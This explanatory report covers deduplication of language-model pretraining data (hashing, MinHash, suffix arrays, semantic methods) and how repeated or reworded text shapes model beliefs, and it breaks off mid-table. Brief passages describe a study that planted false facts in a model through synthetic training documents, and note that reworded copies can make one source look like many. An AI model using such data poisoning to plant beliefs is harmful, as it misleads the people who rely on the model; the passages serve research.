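# Paraphrase-level deduplication of training data and its effects on what language models believe

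## What counts as a duplicate, and what is a model's belief?

Deduplication removes repeated text from the data used to train a language model. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. For each token in the corpus, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable given the text before it. Over trillions of tokens, these small adjustments teach the model grammar, style and many facts. If a passage occurs a thousand times in the corpus, the procedure can adjust the model toward it a thousand times.

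Web text reaches developers through crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a new crawl about once a month, gathered 2.2 billion pages in November 2026, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Much of any crawl is repetition. Sites put the same menus and legal notices on every page, mirrors host copies of whole sites, and businesses generate thousands of pages from one template. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned web corpus of 360 million documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) describes removing near-identical documents from FineWeb-Edu,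 a corpus of educational web pages, which reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. Lines that occurred more than twenty times still made up 11% of the remaining text.

News outlets publish the same articles for commercial reasons. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, since their sample left out most of the articles that could have matched. They labelled 150 matched pairs, of which 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with one owner, 22 were licensed syndication, 8 reproduced one press release and 1 was an aggregator's republication. The other 27 were false matches between different stories whose pages shared a login box or report template.

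Developers remove much of the repeated text in training data. Exact deduplication deletes documents or passages that match character for character or token for token. Near-duplicate deduplication deletes documents that share most of their word sequences, usually found with a hashing method called MinHash. Both methods miss texts that repeat earlier ones in different words. The goal of paraphrase-level deduplication is to keep only one of several such texts, and the main attempt at it is semantic deduplication. A model turns each document into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning, and developers delete documents whose vectors are nearly identical.

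### One news item in six versions

The first difficulty is defining "duplicate". Suppose a news agency sends out this item: "Inspectors found cracks in the piers of the Velm Bridge on Monday. The city has closed it to lorries." Six more texts then appear on the web.

| Version | Text | Word overlap with the agency's item | Same claim about the cracks? | Same source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reprint | Unchanged | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
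| Reprint with a line cut | Inspectors found cracks in the piers of the Velm Bridge on Monday. | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording | The council has barred heavy vehicles from the Velm crossing after a check at the start of the week revealed split supports. | 0.13 | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Lundi, des inspecteurs ont découvert des fissures dans les piles du pont Velm. La ville l'a fermé aux camions. | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
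| Independent report | A diver who examined the Velm Bridge for the harbour authority told the Courier that she had seen cracks in two piers. | 0.19 | Yes | No |
| Denial | Inspectors found no cracks in the piers of the Velm Bridge on Monday. The city has not closed it to lorries. | 0.89 | No, the opposite | No, the city's press office |

The overlap figure is a Jaccard similarity: the number of distinct words that two texts have in common, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The denial and the agency's item share 17 words out of 19. The rewording, which keeps the agency's facts, shares 4 out of 32. (Deduplication software usually compares runs of several words, so a small edit costs more in a text this short and very little in a full article.)

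The pattern extends beyond sentences about bridges. People negate a sentence by adding a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In small test corpora, Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured an average word overlap of about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal, and about 0.06 between an instruction and a faithful rewrite. Using shared words to judge similarity of meaning would have ranked almost all the reversals above the faithful rewrites.

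Shared words are better evidence of a shared source, provided the passage is long, since short phrases recur without copying. Lee and colleagues note that people rarely express an idea identically unless one text derives from the other or both quote a third. However, texts written from the same template can share nearly all their words and still state different facts. C4, for example, contains two near-duplicate flight advertisements whose sentences are the same except that one sells flights from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik.

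The inference also fails in the other direction, because texts can share a source without sharing wording. Metales and colleagues made two copies of each of 200 news articles. They edited one the way newspapers trim news agency stories, and had a language model rewrite the other while keeping every name and number. Their word-matching detector linked 92% of the edited copies to the originals, but none of the rewrites.

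The remaining pair, meaning and source, is the hardest to separate. The rewording and the diver's report both make the claim that the piers have cracks. They differ in whether somebody gathered the information a second time, which is a fact about the world outside the text. The rewording is a reworded copy, a text that derives from an earlier one and keeps its content. The diver's account is an independent report, which makes the same claim on the basis of separately gathered information. Only the diver's account adds evidence for someone deciding whether to drive a lorry over the bridge.

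Metales and colleagues distinguish textual similarity, dependence (whether one report derives from another), independence of sources, and truth. If two outlets agree to publish the same falsehood, their reports are not independent, even though neither is a copy of the other. A claim can be false even when ten independent reports make it, or true when only one does.

Two texts can also share a meaning to different degrees. The diver mentions two piers and says nothing of lorries, so a strict reader could call hers a different story. Whether two texts count as duplicates may even depend on the model being trained. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that a document and its translation push a capable model's parameters in similar directions, while a weak model responds more to surface features such as the language.

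### Memorization, factual recall and belief

Three different things can remain in a model after it has trained on the bridge story, and experimenters measure each with its own test.

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Researchers usually test it by giving the model the opening of a training document and comparing its continuation with the original. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) required an exact match on the last 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues instead generated 100,000 texts from their models without a prompt and counted the tokens that fell inside a 50-token run copied from the training data.

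Factual recall is the ability to give a fact when the question uses wording the model did not see in training. *How do language models learn facts?*, a 2025 paper, illustrates this by distinguishing knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

*How do language models learn facts?* defines knowledge as information that a model stores independently of the specific form in which it appeared in training. The answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows, so careful tests use several differently worded questions.

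Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built such a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model supplies it more than half the time in at least one of two tasks that first show the model the original text leading up to the fact. They count it as *known* only if the model answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time. The questions vary in phrasing and direction: which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and at which club did Oasis play its first gig? *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) uses a finer-grained method. Rather than scoring the model's answers, it tracks the probability that the model gives to the right words in the original sentence, in a reworded one, and in one that requires combining facts.

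Belief, as a measurable thing, is a model's stable tendency to assign more probability to a claim than to its rivals, across different wordings of the question. For a question *q* with rival answers *a* and *b*, the quantity of interest is the log-odds

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(b \mid q)}$$

and the model believes *a* in this sense if the value stays above zero when *q* changes its phrasing. For the bridge, *a* is "cracks" and *b* is "no cracks". Nothing here implies an inner conviction.

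Testing a belief with several wordings matters because the result from a single prompt could depend heavily on its phrasing. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. They found that changing only the phrasing of the question could change how often a model gave its memorized answer by up to 80 percentage points.

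Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the word "belief" should be applied to language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) left that question aside and tested whether one number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicts what a model does. They gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was whether a patient has kidney disease. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and did much worse for weaker ones. This is decent support for treating belief as a real regularity in strong models, at least on yes-or-no questions, but it suggests caution about small models, which researchers can most easily afford to train from scratch.

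Two claims can seem equally probable when a model evaluates each alone, even if the model abandons one much sooner when related claims are introduced. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to measure this difference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something similar by planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Some versions of the model received the false fact in a prompt, and others were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with it. Both kinds used the false fact in practical tasks. When a second model argued against it, the prompted versions often gave it up, while the trained versions mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. An experiment that puts ten copies of a claim in a prompt is therefore weak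 evidence about the effect of training on ten copies.

A model can have any of the three without the others. It may complete the agency's item perfectly and still fail on "Which bridge did the city close to lorries?", because reproducing a string and using its content are different skills, as *Physics of Language Models* (2023) stresses. In a similar result for large models, Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% unless they reasoned before answering. Models also very often learn facts without memorizing any document that contains them, according to Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

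Belief differs from both. A model that has memorized the agency's item and the city's denial can recite either one, but this doesn't show which its answer will favour when someone simply asks about the cracks. Slocum and colleagues trained one model that used a false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, then identified the same law as an error when they asked it to criticize a text. The model recalled the planted law very well, but by the definition above it had no settled belief about it.

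### Two opposed worries

Suppose a corpus holds the agency's item, the six versions, and nothing else about the bridge. Six of the seven texts support the claim that there are cracks, so the claim's apparent prevalence, meaning the share of the corpus's statements on the question that support it, is 86%. Counted by source, the share is 67%, because two sources (the agency and the diver) assert the cracks and one (the city) denies them.

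Exact deduplication removes one text and brings the apparent prevalence to 83%. Removing the shortened reprint as well brings it to 80%. The rewording and the translation remain, and a real corpus could contain hundreds of each. Leaving reworded copies in is a concern because one source then looks like many, and anyone who wants a claim to look widely reported can have a language model reword it many times. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a model's beliefs follow apparent prevalence, though some models do accept a false claim more readily when a prompt contains several reprints of it.

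If a filter deleted every text derived from the agency's item and nothing else, the claim's apparent prevalence would be 67%, the same as the count by source. But real filters have access only to the text. A filter that merged all texts making the same claim would delete the diver's account along with the copies, leaving one assertion and one denial. The apparent prevalence would then be 50%, the same as if nobody had corroborated the story. A filter that treated the denial as another light edit of the agency's item could delete it along with the reprints, raising the apparent prevalence to 100%.

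The opposite worry is that removing copies also removes something useful, and not only corroboration. Models may learn facts in the first place by seeing them restated. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented events, bare structured lists of the facts improved the models' answers least, and varied documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries improved them more. Lee and colleagues, who made the early case for deduplication, acknowledged that answering questions without reference material requires some memorization, and that deleting a repeated passage may remove only the attribution and leave the content without an author. Wang and colleagues examined repeated passages in web text. Those with very many copies were mostly templates and notices, while those with only a few were ordinary paragraphs, quotations and later versions of the same document,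 much of it worth keeping.

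## How do exact and near-duplicate deduplication work, and which do training pipelines use?

Finding copies by comparing every document with every other is practical only for small collections. In *FOLD* (2026), Bore, Mishra and colleagues needed five days on a 32-core machine to compare all pairs among 3 million web pages. The corpus behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, held 38.7 billion documents before deduplication. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so the same machine would need about two million years to compare them all. Practical methods skip nearly all the pairs by computing a short representation of each text and arranging the results so that copies end up next to each other.

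### Exact copies: hashes, Bloom filters and suffix arrays

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost always get different ones. To remove identical documents, a program computes each document's hash in turn and keeps a list of the hashes. If a document's hash is already on the list, the program deletes the document. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden et al., 2023) used this method with 128-bit hashes on a corpus of mostly Scandinavian text.

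Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, so document hashing would catch only the identical reprint among the six later versions of the Velm Bridge story. Newspapers often make such small changes. In one news corpus, Lee and colleagues found two copies of an agency story that differed only in their first words, "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one and "(AP)" in the other. Developers can catch more duplicates by hashing smaller pieces of text. C4's developers hashed each paragraph. RealNews's developers hashed the first 100 characters of each of the corpus's 31 million news articles, which would still miss the Mineola pair.

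A list of hashes also takes up a lot of memory when the corpus is large. A Bloom filter replaces the list with a long row of bits, all of which start at 0. To add an item, the program applies *k* hash functions to it. Each function picks one position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program looks at the item's *k* positions. If any bit is 0, the item is new. If all are 1, the program treats the item as a repeat, though other items may have set those bits by chance. A Bloom filter therefore never overlooks a repeat but sometimes mistakes a new item for one. With *n* items in *m* bits, the rate of such mistakes is

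$$\varepsilon = \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

At seven hash functions and a 1% error rate, this comes to fewer than ten bits per item, however long the items are.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used a Bloom filter to build DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. They put runs of 13 tokens into the filter instead of whole documents. The program deletes a paragraph if more than a set share of its runs are already in the filter, and applies the same test to the whole document. Mistakes about single runs therefore rarely cause a wrongful deletion. If a document has 100 runs, 60 of which really occurred earlier, and the program deletes documents above 80%, the filter would have to wrongly match about 20 of the other 40 runs. At a 1% error rate, the chance of this is below one in 100 million. So Li and colleagues could accept the 1% rate, which takes about a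 sixth of the memory of a practically error-free filter.

This version can find near-duplicates as well as exact ones, but it compares each document with the corpus as a whole. It can therefore remove a page whose sentences occur across many different pages, even if no single page resembles it.

Suffix arrays find repeated passages wherever they begin. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a corpus into one string. A suffix is the text from any position in the string to the end, and a suffix array lists the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For "banana", the order is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. "Ana" occurs twice, and the two suffixes that begin with it are next to each other in the list. The same is true of any repeated passage in a corpus, so the program can find every repetition in one pass down the list.

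When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, Lee and colleagues removed it from one of them. Sequences shorter than ten tokens often repeat in ordinary language, but every 25-token match they inspected was a genuine duplicate, and they doubled that length to be safe. The method uses a suffix array, which took under 12 hours to build for C4's 350 gigabytes on one machine with 96 processor cores.

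A 50-token minimum misses repeated texts shorter than that. The agency's bridge item has 19 words, so on its own it could appear in the corpus any number of times without being detected. Lee and colleagues saw the same effect in a corpus of single news sentences, 90% of which were under 50 tokens. The suffix array marked only 0.76% of the corpus's tokens as repeated, while their near-duplicate method flagged 4.86% of its sentences.

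### Near-duplicates: MinHash

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, is the usual way to find documents that share most but not all of their text. It starts by cutting each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of usually five words. The agency's item has fifteen, starting with "Inspectors found cracks in the" and "found cracks in the piers". The similarity *s* of two documents is the Jaccard similarity of their sets of shingles, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two combined. The shortened reprint and the agency's item share 8 of 15 shingles, so *s* = 0.53. The denial and the agency's item share 9 of 23, so *s* = 0.39. The rewording, the translation and the diver's report share no shingles with the agency's item.

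Next, the program applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with many different hash functions, and the list of smallest results is the document's signature. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 112 hash functions, so every signature had 112 numbers, regardless of the document's length.

Keeping the smallest result works because every shingle in the two documents' combined set has the same chance of getting the smallest hash. The documents have the same minimum exactly when that shingle occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the combined set, which is *s*. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates *s*, so the program can compare signatures instead of the texts.

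Comparing all pairs of signatures would still take too long. A technique called locality-sensitive hashing cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers agree in at least one band, and the program can find such pairs by sorting the bands. The chance that a pair becomes a candidate follows in a few steps:

- One number agrees with probability *s*.
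- All *r* numbers in a band agree with probability *s*<sup>*r*</sup>.
- A band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*<sup>*r*</sup>, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup>.

So the chance of catching the pair is

$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes. For two documents with *s* = 0.75, each band matches with probability 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.10. All 14 bands fail to match with probability 0.90<sup>14</sup>, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of catching the pair. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which takes 9,000 hash functions. The table shows the formula's results for both settings.

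| Similarity *s* | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 1.8 billion | Practically zero |
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.99% |

The larger signature separates near-duplicates from other pairs more sharply, but Penedo and colleagues chose the smaller one because it needed far less computing and storage.

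A thorough rewording is far from the boundary in both columns. Frias's faithful rewrites shared about 6% of their single words with the originals, and five-word runs survive rewording less often than single words do. Changing the settings doesn't solve the problem, because if two texts share no five-word run, *s* is 0 and the formula gives zero for every *b* and *r*.

MinHash has the opposite problem with reversals, which can share nearly all their wording with the original. The denial of the bridge story avoids a match only because the text is so short. If the agency's story ran to 600 words and someone reversed it by inserting "no" in one place and "not" in another, each insertion would break four shingles and create five new ones. *s* would then be about 0.97, and the program would almost certainly treat the two articles as copies, although they contradict each other.

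### From candidate pairs to deletions

Some developers check the candidate pairs before deleting anything. Lee and colleagues first required an actual Jaccard similarity above 0.8, then an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity depends on how many token insertions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn one document into the other. Penedo and colleagues skipped these checks and treated every candidate pair as duplicates.

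The next step is to combine matching pairs into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, Penedo and colleagues put all three documents in one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Such chains can join many unrelated documents. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) ran MinHash on 87.7 million documents to build a Tamil language model. Boilerplate shared by many news sites linked unrelated articles into one group of 259,644 documents. Keeping only one document from that group would have deleted the rest. They changed the rule for large groups so that a document was deleted only if it shared a band with a higher-ranked document.

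Finally, the program has to choose which copy to keep. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues picked one at random from each cluster. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy. A Bloom filter keeps whichever copy the program reads first. None of these rules depends on which text is the original or which is accurate. If a long article and a near-identical version that denies its claim end up in one FineWeb cluster, the program keeps one of the two claims at random.

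MinHash also misses some near-duplicates. In Bore and colleagues' test on 3 million pages, a standard MinHash pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates found by the five-day comparison. *LSHBloom* (2024) compares several other methods. A filter that looked only for repeated paragraphs found fewer than 40% of the duplicates. The method behind DCLM-Baseline was among the best at finding duplicates, but it wrongly flagged more documents than MinHash did, particularly in collections with few duplicates.

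### How much duplication is there?

In the best-known early measurements, Lee and colleagues (2021) used MinHash to flag 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews as near-duplicates. Passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the same corpus made up 7.18% of C4's tokens and 19.4% of RealNews's. These duplicates remained even though C4 had already been deduplicated by hashing paragraphs, and RealNews by hashing the first 100 characters of each document. In the news corpora, many near-duplicates were the same article published on several sites with slightly different formatting.

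Most of C4's clusters were small. About 1.8 million contained two documents, but 280 contained more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933. Much of this text was computer-generated, with only the names, products or dates changed. English Wikipedia, which people edit by hand, had a near-duplicate rate of 0.39%.

Duplication rates are much higher in newer corpora before cleaning. C4 comes from a single crawl, but developers now combine around a hundred, and each crawl revisits many of the same pages. In the web data for *Olmo 3*, 67% of the documents were exact copies of others. Bore and colleagues found that even in a sample from one Common Crawl snapshot, 40% of the documents were near-duplicates.

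Datasets that look separate can also overlap heavily. Kumaresan and colleagues first estimated that their sources contained about 45 billion tokens of text originally written in Tamil. Removing near-duplicates lowered the estimate to between 16 and 19 billion, because most public Tamil datasets come from the same few crawls.

### What open pipelines do

Hugging Face's FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus, draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all of them, working from the newest snapshot to the oldest and deleting any document that matched one they had already processed. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. To their surprise, models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on the data before deduplication.

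To find out why, they trained two models on text from a late 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication. The other used 171 billion tokens from the deleted text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. This is probably because good pages tend to stay online and appear again in later crawls, so the procedure deletes their older copies, while junk that appears only once has no duplicate and is kept.

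Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of this data performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus. Models trained on the version deduplicated across all snapshots had done clearly worse than the RefinedWeb models. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing very large clusters, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

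This finding has influenced later work, but it comes from models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20 trillion. A small sample contains few of the copies in the full corpus. Penedo and colleagues showed this with a simulated corpus in which every document had 100 copies. In a sample of a billion tokens, almost every document appeared just once. Their comparison is therefore weaker evidence about training on the whole corpus, which includes the copies.

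They also measured only benchmark scores. Deduplicating each crawl separately can make a claim appear more prevalent simply because its page stayed online. A page that was up for the whole period could enter the corpus up to 96 times without anyone having copied it.

Li and colleagues compared deduplication methods by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on data processed with different combinations of them. They scored the models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy.

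| Method | Tokens removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.7 |
| Document hashing | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
| Document hashing and MinHash | 24% | 25.0 |
| Suffix array | 33% | 26.6 |
| Bloom filter | 26% | 26.8 |
| Document hashing, MinHash and suffix array | 41% | 26.8 |

Every deduplication method scored higher than no deduplication, but the differences between methods are hard to trust. Hashing and MinHash together scored lower than either alone, probably because of random variation between training runs. With larger models, the Bloom filter and the combination of MinHash and suffix arrays scored within 0.2 points of each other. Li and colleagues chose the Bloom filter for DCLM-Baseline because it was easier to run on very large corpora.

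*Olmo 3* used three methods in sequence to deduplicate Dolma 3, its training corpus. Document hashing removed exact copies, reducing 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion. MinHash then flagged 23% of the remainder as near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, a suffix array found repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, mostly boilerplate such as headers and footers. Removing these repeats while keeping at least one copy of each passage cut the remaining text by 14%. Document hashing covered the entire corpus, but MinHash ran separately on 32 parts and the suffix array on 57, so near-duplicates in different parts could survive.

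Exact deduplication usually comes first because it takes little computing. Öhman and colleagues note that the near-duplicate step would probably remove identical documents anyway, but it needs much more computing and memory, so it helps to shrink the corpus first. For Dolma 3, hashing removed two thirds of the documents before the MinHash step.

Newer projects use the same tools. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes using substring matching to find exact repeats and MinHash to find near-duplicates. Kumaresan and colleagues reversed the usual order, running MinHash first and an exact pass near the end.

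### Putting repetition back

After removing copies, some developers repeat the documents they consider best. *Olmo 3*'s developers sorted the deduplicated web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and planned to use the better pages more than once. They avoided repeating any category of data more than about four to seven times, because further repetition adds little. The quality scores came from a classifier whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and popular explanations from Reddit. How common a claim appears to be in the final training data can therefore depend on whether the pages that contain it are written in a style the classifier scores highly.

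*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to many languages, calls a similar step "rehydration". Its developers decided how often to repeat a document partly from the number of copies it originally had. They checked how many documents their quality filters rejected at each size of duplicate cluster, and repeated documents more often when they came from sizes with fewer rejections. This generally improved the models trained on the data.

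Developers disagree about how the number of copies of a document relates to its quality. *Olmo 3* cites earlier evidence that documents with more copies tend to be better, while *FineWeb2* reports that the most heavily copied documents are generally worse. Both could be right if quality rises with the number of copies up to a point and then falls.

Repeating one document exactly may also affect a model differently from keeping several near-copies of it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) includes an early comparison of two models with 7 billion parameters. The model trained on up to four near-duplicates of each document scored 37.4 on a broad test of knowledge, while the model trained for four passes over a single copy scored 32.4. The paper says the difference needs more study, and one pair of training runs isn't enough to confirm it.

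Repeating training text may be unavoidable for less common languages. Kumaresan and colleagues needed about 29 billion tokens of Tamil, but their final collection had only 13.9 billion tokens of native text. They repeated their most carefully selected sources up to four times and the general web text about 2.2 times.

### Corpora that keep growing

Developers often add new crawls to a corpus they have already deduplicated. They then need to check each new document against the whole corpus, and rerunning deduplication from scratch every time takes a lot of compute. Two systems from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

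In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) keep the standard MinHash procedure but store the bands on disk in sorted lists for fast lookup. For a billion documents, the lists used 128 bytes per document and took about 1.75 hours to build, excluding the time to compute the signatures. A conventional table in memory needed about 6.5 kilobytes per document and exceeded the 900-gigabyte limit before reaching 200 million documents. Their company, Zyphra, has used the system on more than 30 billion documents. Each list also records its source dataset, so developers can withdraw a dataset later, for instance after a legal complaint.

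Bore and colleagues instead link similar documents in a graph. To check a new document, their program starts at one point in the graph and follows links toward closer and closer matches, so it examines only a small part of the corpus. Ordinary Jaccard similarity guided this search poorly because too many documents had equal or nearly equal scores, so the team added a more detailed representation of each document to distinguish them. With 30 million documents, the system found 94 to 97% of the duplicates that a conventional pipeline found, at up to eight times the speed.

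Both systems keep the earlier document and remove the later one. If a news site corrects one figure in a long article, the new version will almost certainly match the old one, so the corpus will keep the error. A rule that keeps the latest copy, as in Dolma 3, would favour the corrected version.

### Do leading laboratories use semantic deduplication?

The published recipes for FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 all deduplicate by comparing wording. While developing DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues also tested semantic deduplication, which compares embeddings. They grouped about 100 million documents by meaning and discarded a quarter of the data. A model trained on the rest scored 27.1, compared with 27.5 without this step. They suspected that the choice of embedding model mattered a lot, but the method was too expensive for them to use on the full corpus.

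Leading commercial laboratories have made much less information public. Penedo and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-3 (2020) and Gopher (2021) used MinHash. Since then, companies have often said little about their data, even when they release their models. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models described the training data only in broad terms, if at all. We therefore can't tell from the open recipes whether these companies remove reworded copies from their pretraining data.

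## Can semantic deduplication tell a reworded copy from an independent report?

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings, so it can match two texts that share no wording. The best-known method comes from *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes semantic duplicates from semantically redundant data. Semantic duplicates have largely the same content, like two crops of one photograph or a sentence with synonyms swapped in. Semantically redundant data overlap in content but have separate origins, like photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. This distinction is close to the one between a reworded copy and an independent report. Abbas and colleagues expected a strict similarity threshold to find the duplicates and a looser one to also catch redundant data.

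### How SemDeDup works

SemDeDup has five steps:

1. A model turns each document into an embedding. For text, Abbas and colleagues used a small language model with 125 million parameters and took its internal state at the document's last token.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. For text, *k* was 11,000.
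3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Pairs with a similarity of at least 1 − *ε* count as duplicates.
5. From each group of duplicates, the program keeps the document least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes the rest.

Clustering makes the method practical, because comparing only within *k* equal clusters cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about *k*. But the program misses any duplicates that fall into different clusters.

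Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold *ε* by adjusting it until the method left the amount of data they wanted. They did not base it on a measured boundary between texts that mean the same thing and texts that do not.

### Results on images and on text

The strongest results are for images. Abbas and colleagues trained models to match images with captions, using 440 million pairs from LAION, a public web collection. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Removing 37% of the data did not reduce accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. Removing half lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and halved the training time.

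The gains on text were smaller. Abbas and colleagues trained language models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on parts of C4 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With one pass over the data, the models got worse as SemDeDup removed more, but not as much as they did with random removal. Keeping 80% of the data with SemDeDup gave about the same perplexity as keeping 96% with the near-duplicate method of Lee and colleagues. Models trained for several passes over heavily reduced data matched models trained for one pass over the full data, with 10 to 15% less computing.

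At strict thresholds, SemDeDup mostly removed templated pages from C4 that differed in a few words, such as a place name. These are almost the opposite of paraphrases, because they keep the wording and change a detail. At looser thresholds, it also removed differently worded advertisements for Nike shoes. Measuring the trained models' perplexity can't show whether they lost facts or changed their beliefs.

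### D4 and its successors

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, added a second stage, diversification, to SemDeDup. They noticed that templated pages formed dense clumps that took up many of the clusters. D4 therefore runs SemDeDup first, keeping 75% of the documents, and then clusters those documents again. It discards the ones nearest to the new cluster centres, which are the most typical.

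In tests, D4 kept a quarter of the documents from web text that had already gone through MinHash. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens from this selection reached the perplexity of a model trained on randomly chosen documents in about 20% fewer steps, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2% higher. In a smaller experiment, two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 worked better than one pass over 40 billion random tokens. However, the models trained on D4's selection predicted ordinary web pages less well, probably because D4 had removed typical pages like those in the tests.

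D4's last stage tends to delete documents that are typical of their cluster, regardless of where they came from. If twenty reporters investigated the Velm Bridge separately and wrote articles that were typical of their cluster, D4 could delete those articles even if no one had copied anything.

Embedding 400 billion tokens for D4 took about 888 GPU-hours. Tirumala and colleagues estimated that, net of this, D4 saved 3,412 GPU-hours in training their largest model. At the same rate, embedding FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 33,000 GPU-hours before any clustering, which a large developer could manage.

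NVIDIA includes semantic deduplication in its data-curation software. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes using it after MinHash to prepare 4.5 million documents for a model specialized in manufacturing. Some current pipelines don't use it. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses hashing, MinHash and edit distance, all of which depend on wording.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied semantic deduplication at a much larger scale in *CuraWeb*, to build a corpus of 2 trillion tokens at the Chinese company Meituan. MinHash reduced 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and the semantic step reduced these to 6.4 billion. The semantic step mainly removed versions of the same web page crawled at different times and templated pages, such as tax calculators for different jurisdictions. They describe the templated pages as equivalent in meaning, but a page with one state's tax rate doesn't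 contain another state's.

They also used GPT-4o, a language model, to check pairs of documents at each level of similarity. The table shows how many of the matches were wrong.

| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches | Wrong matches after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
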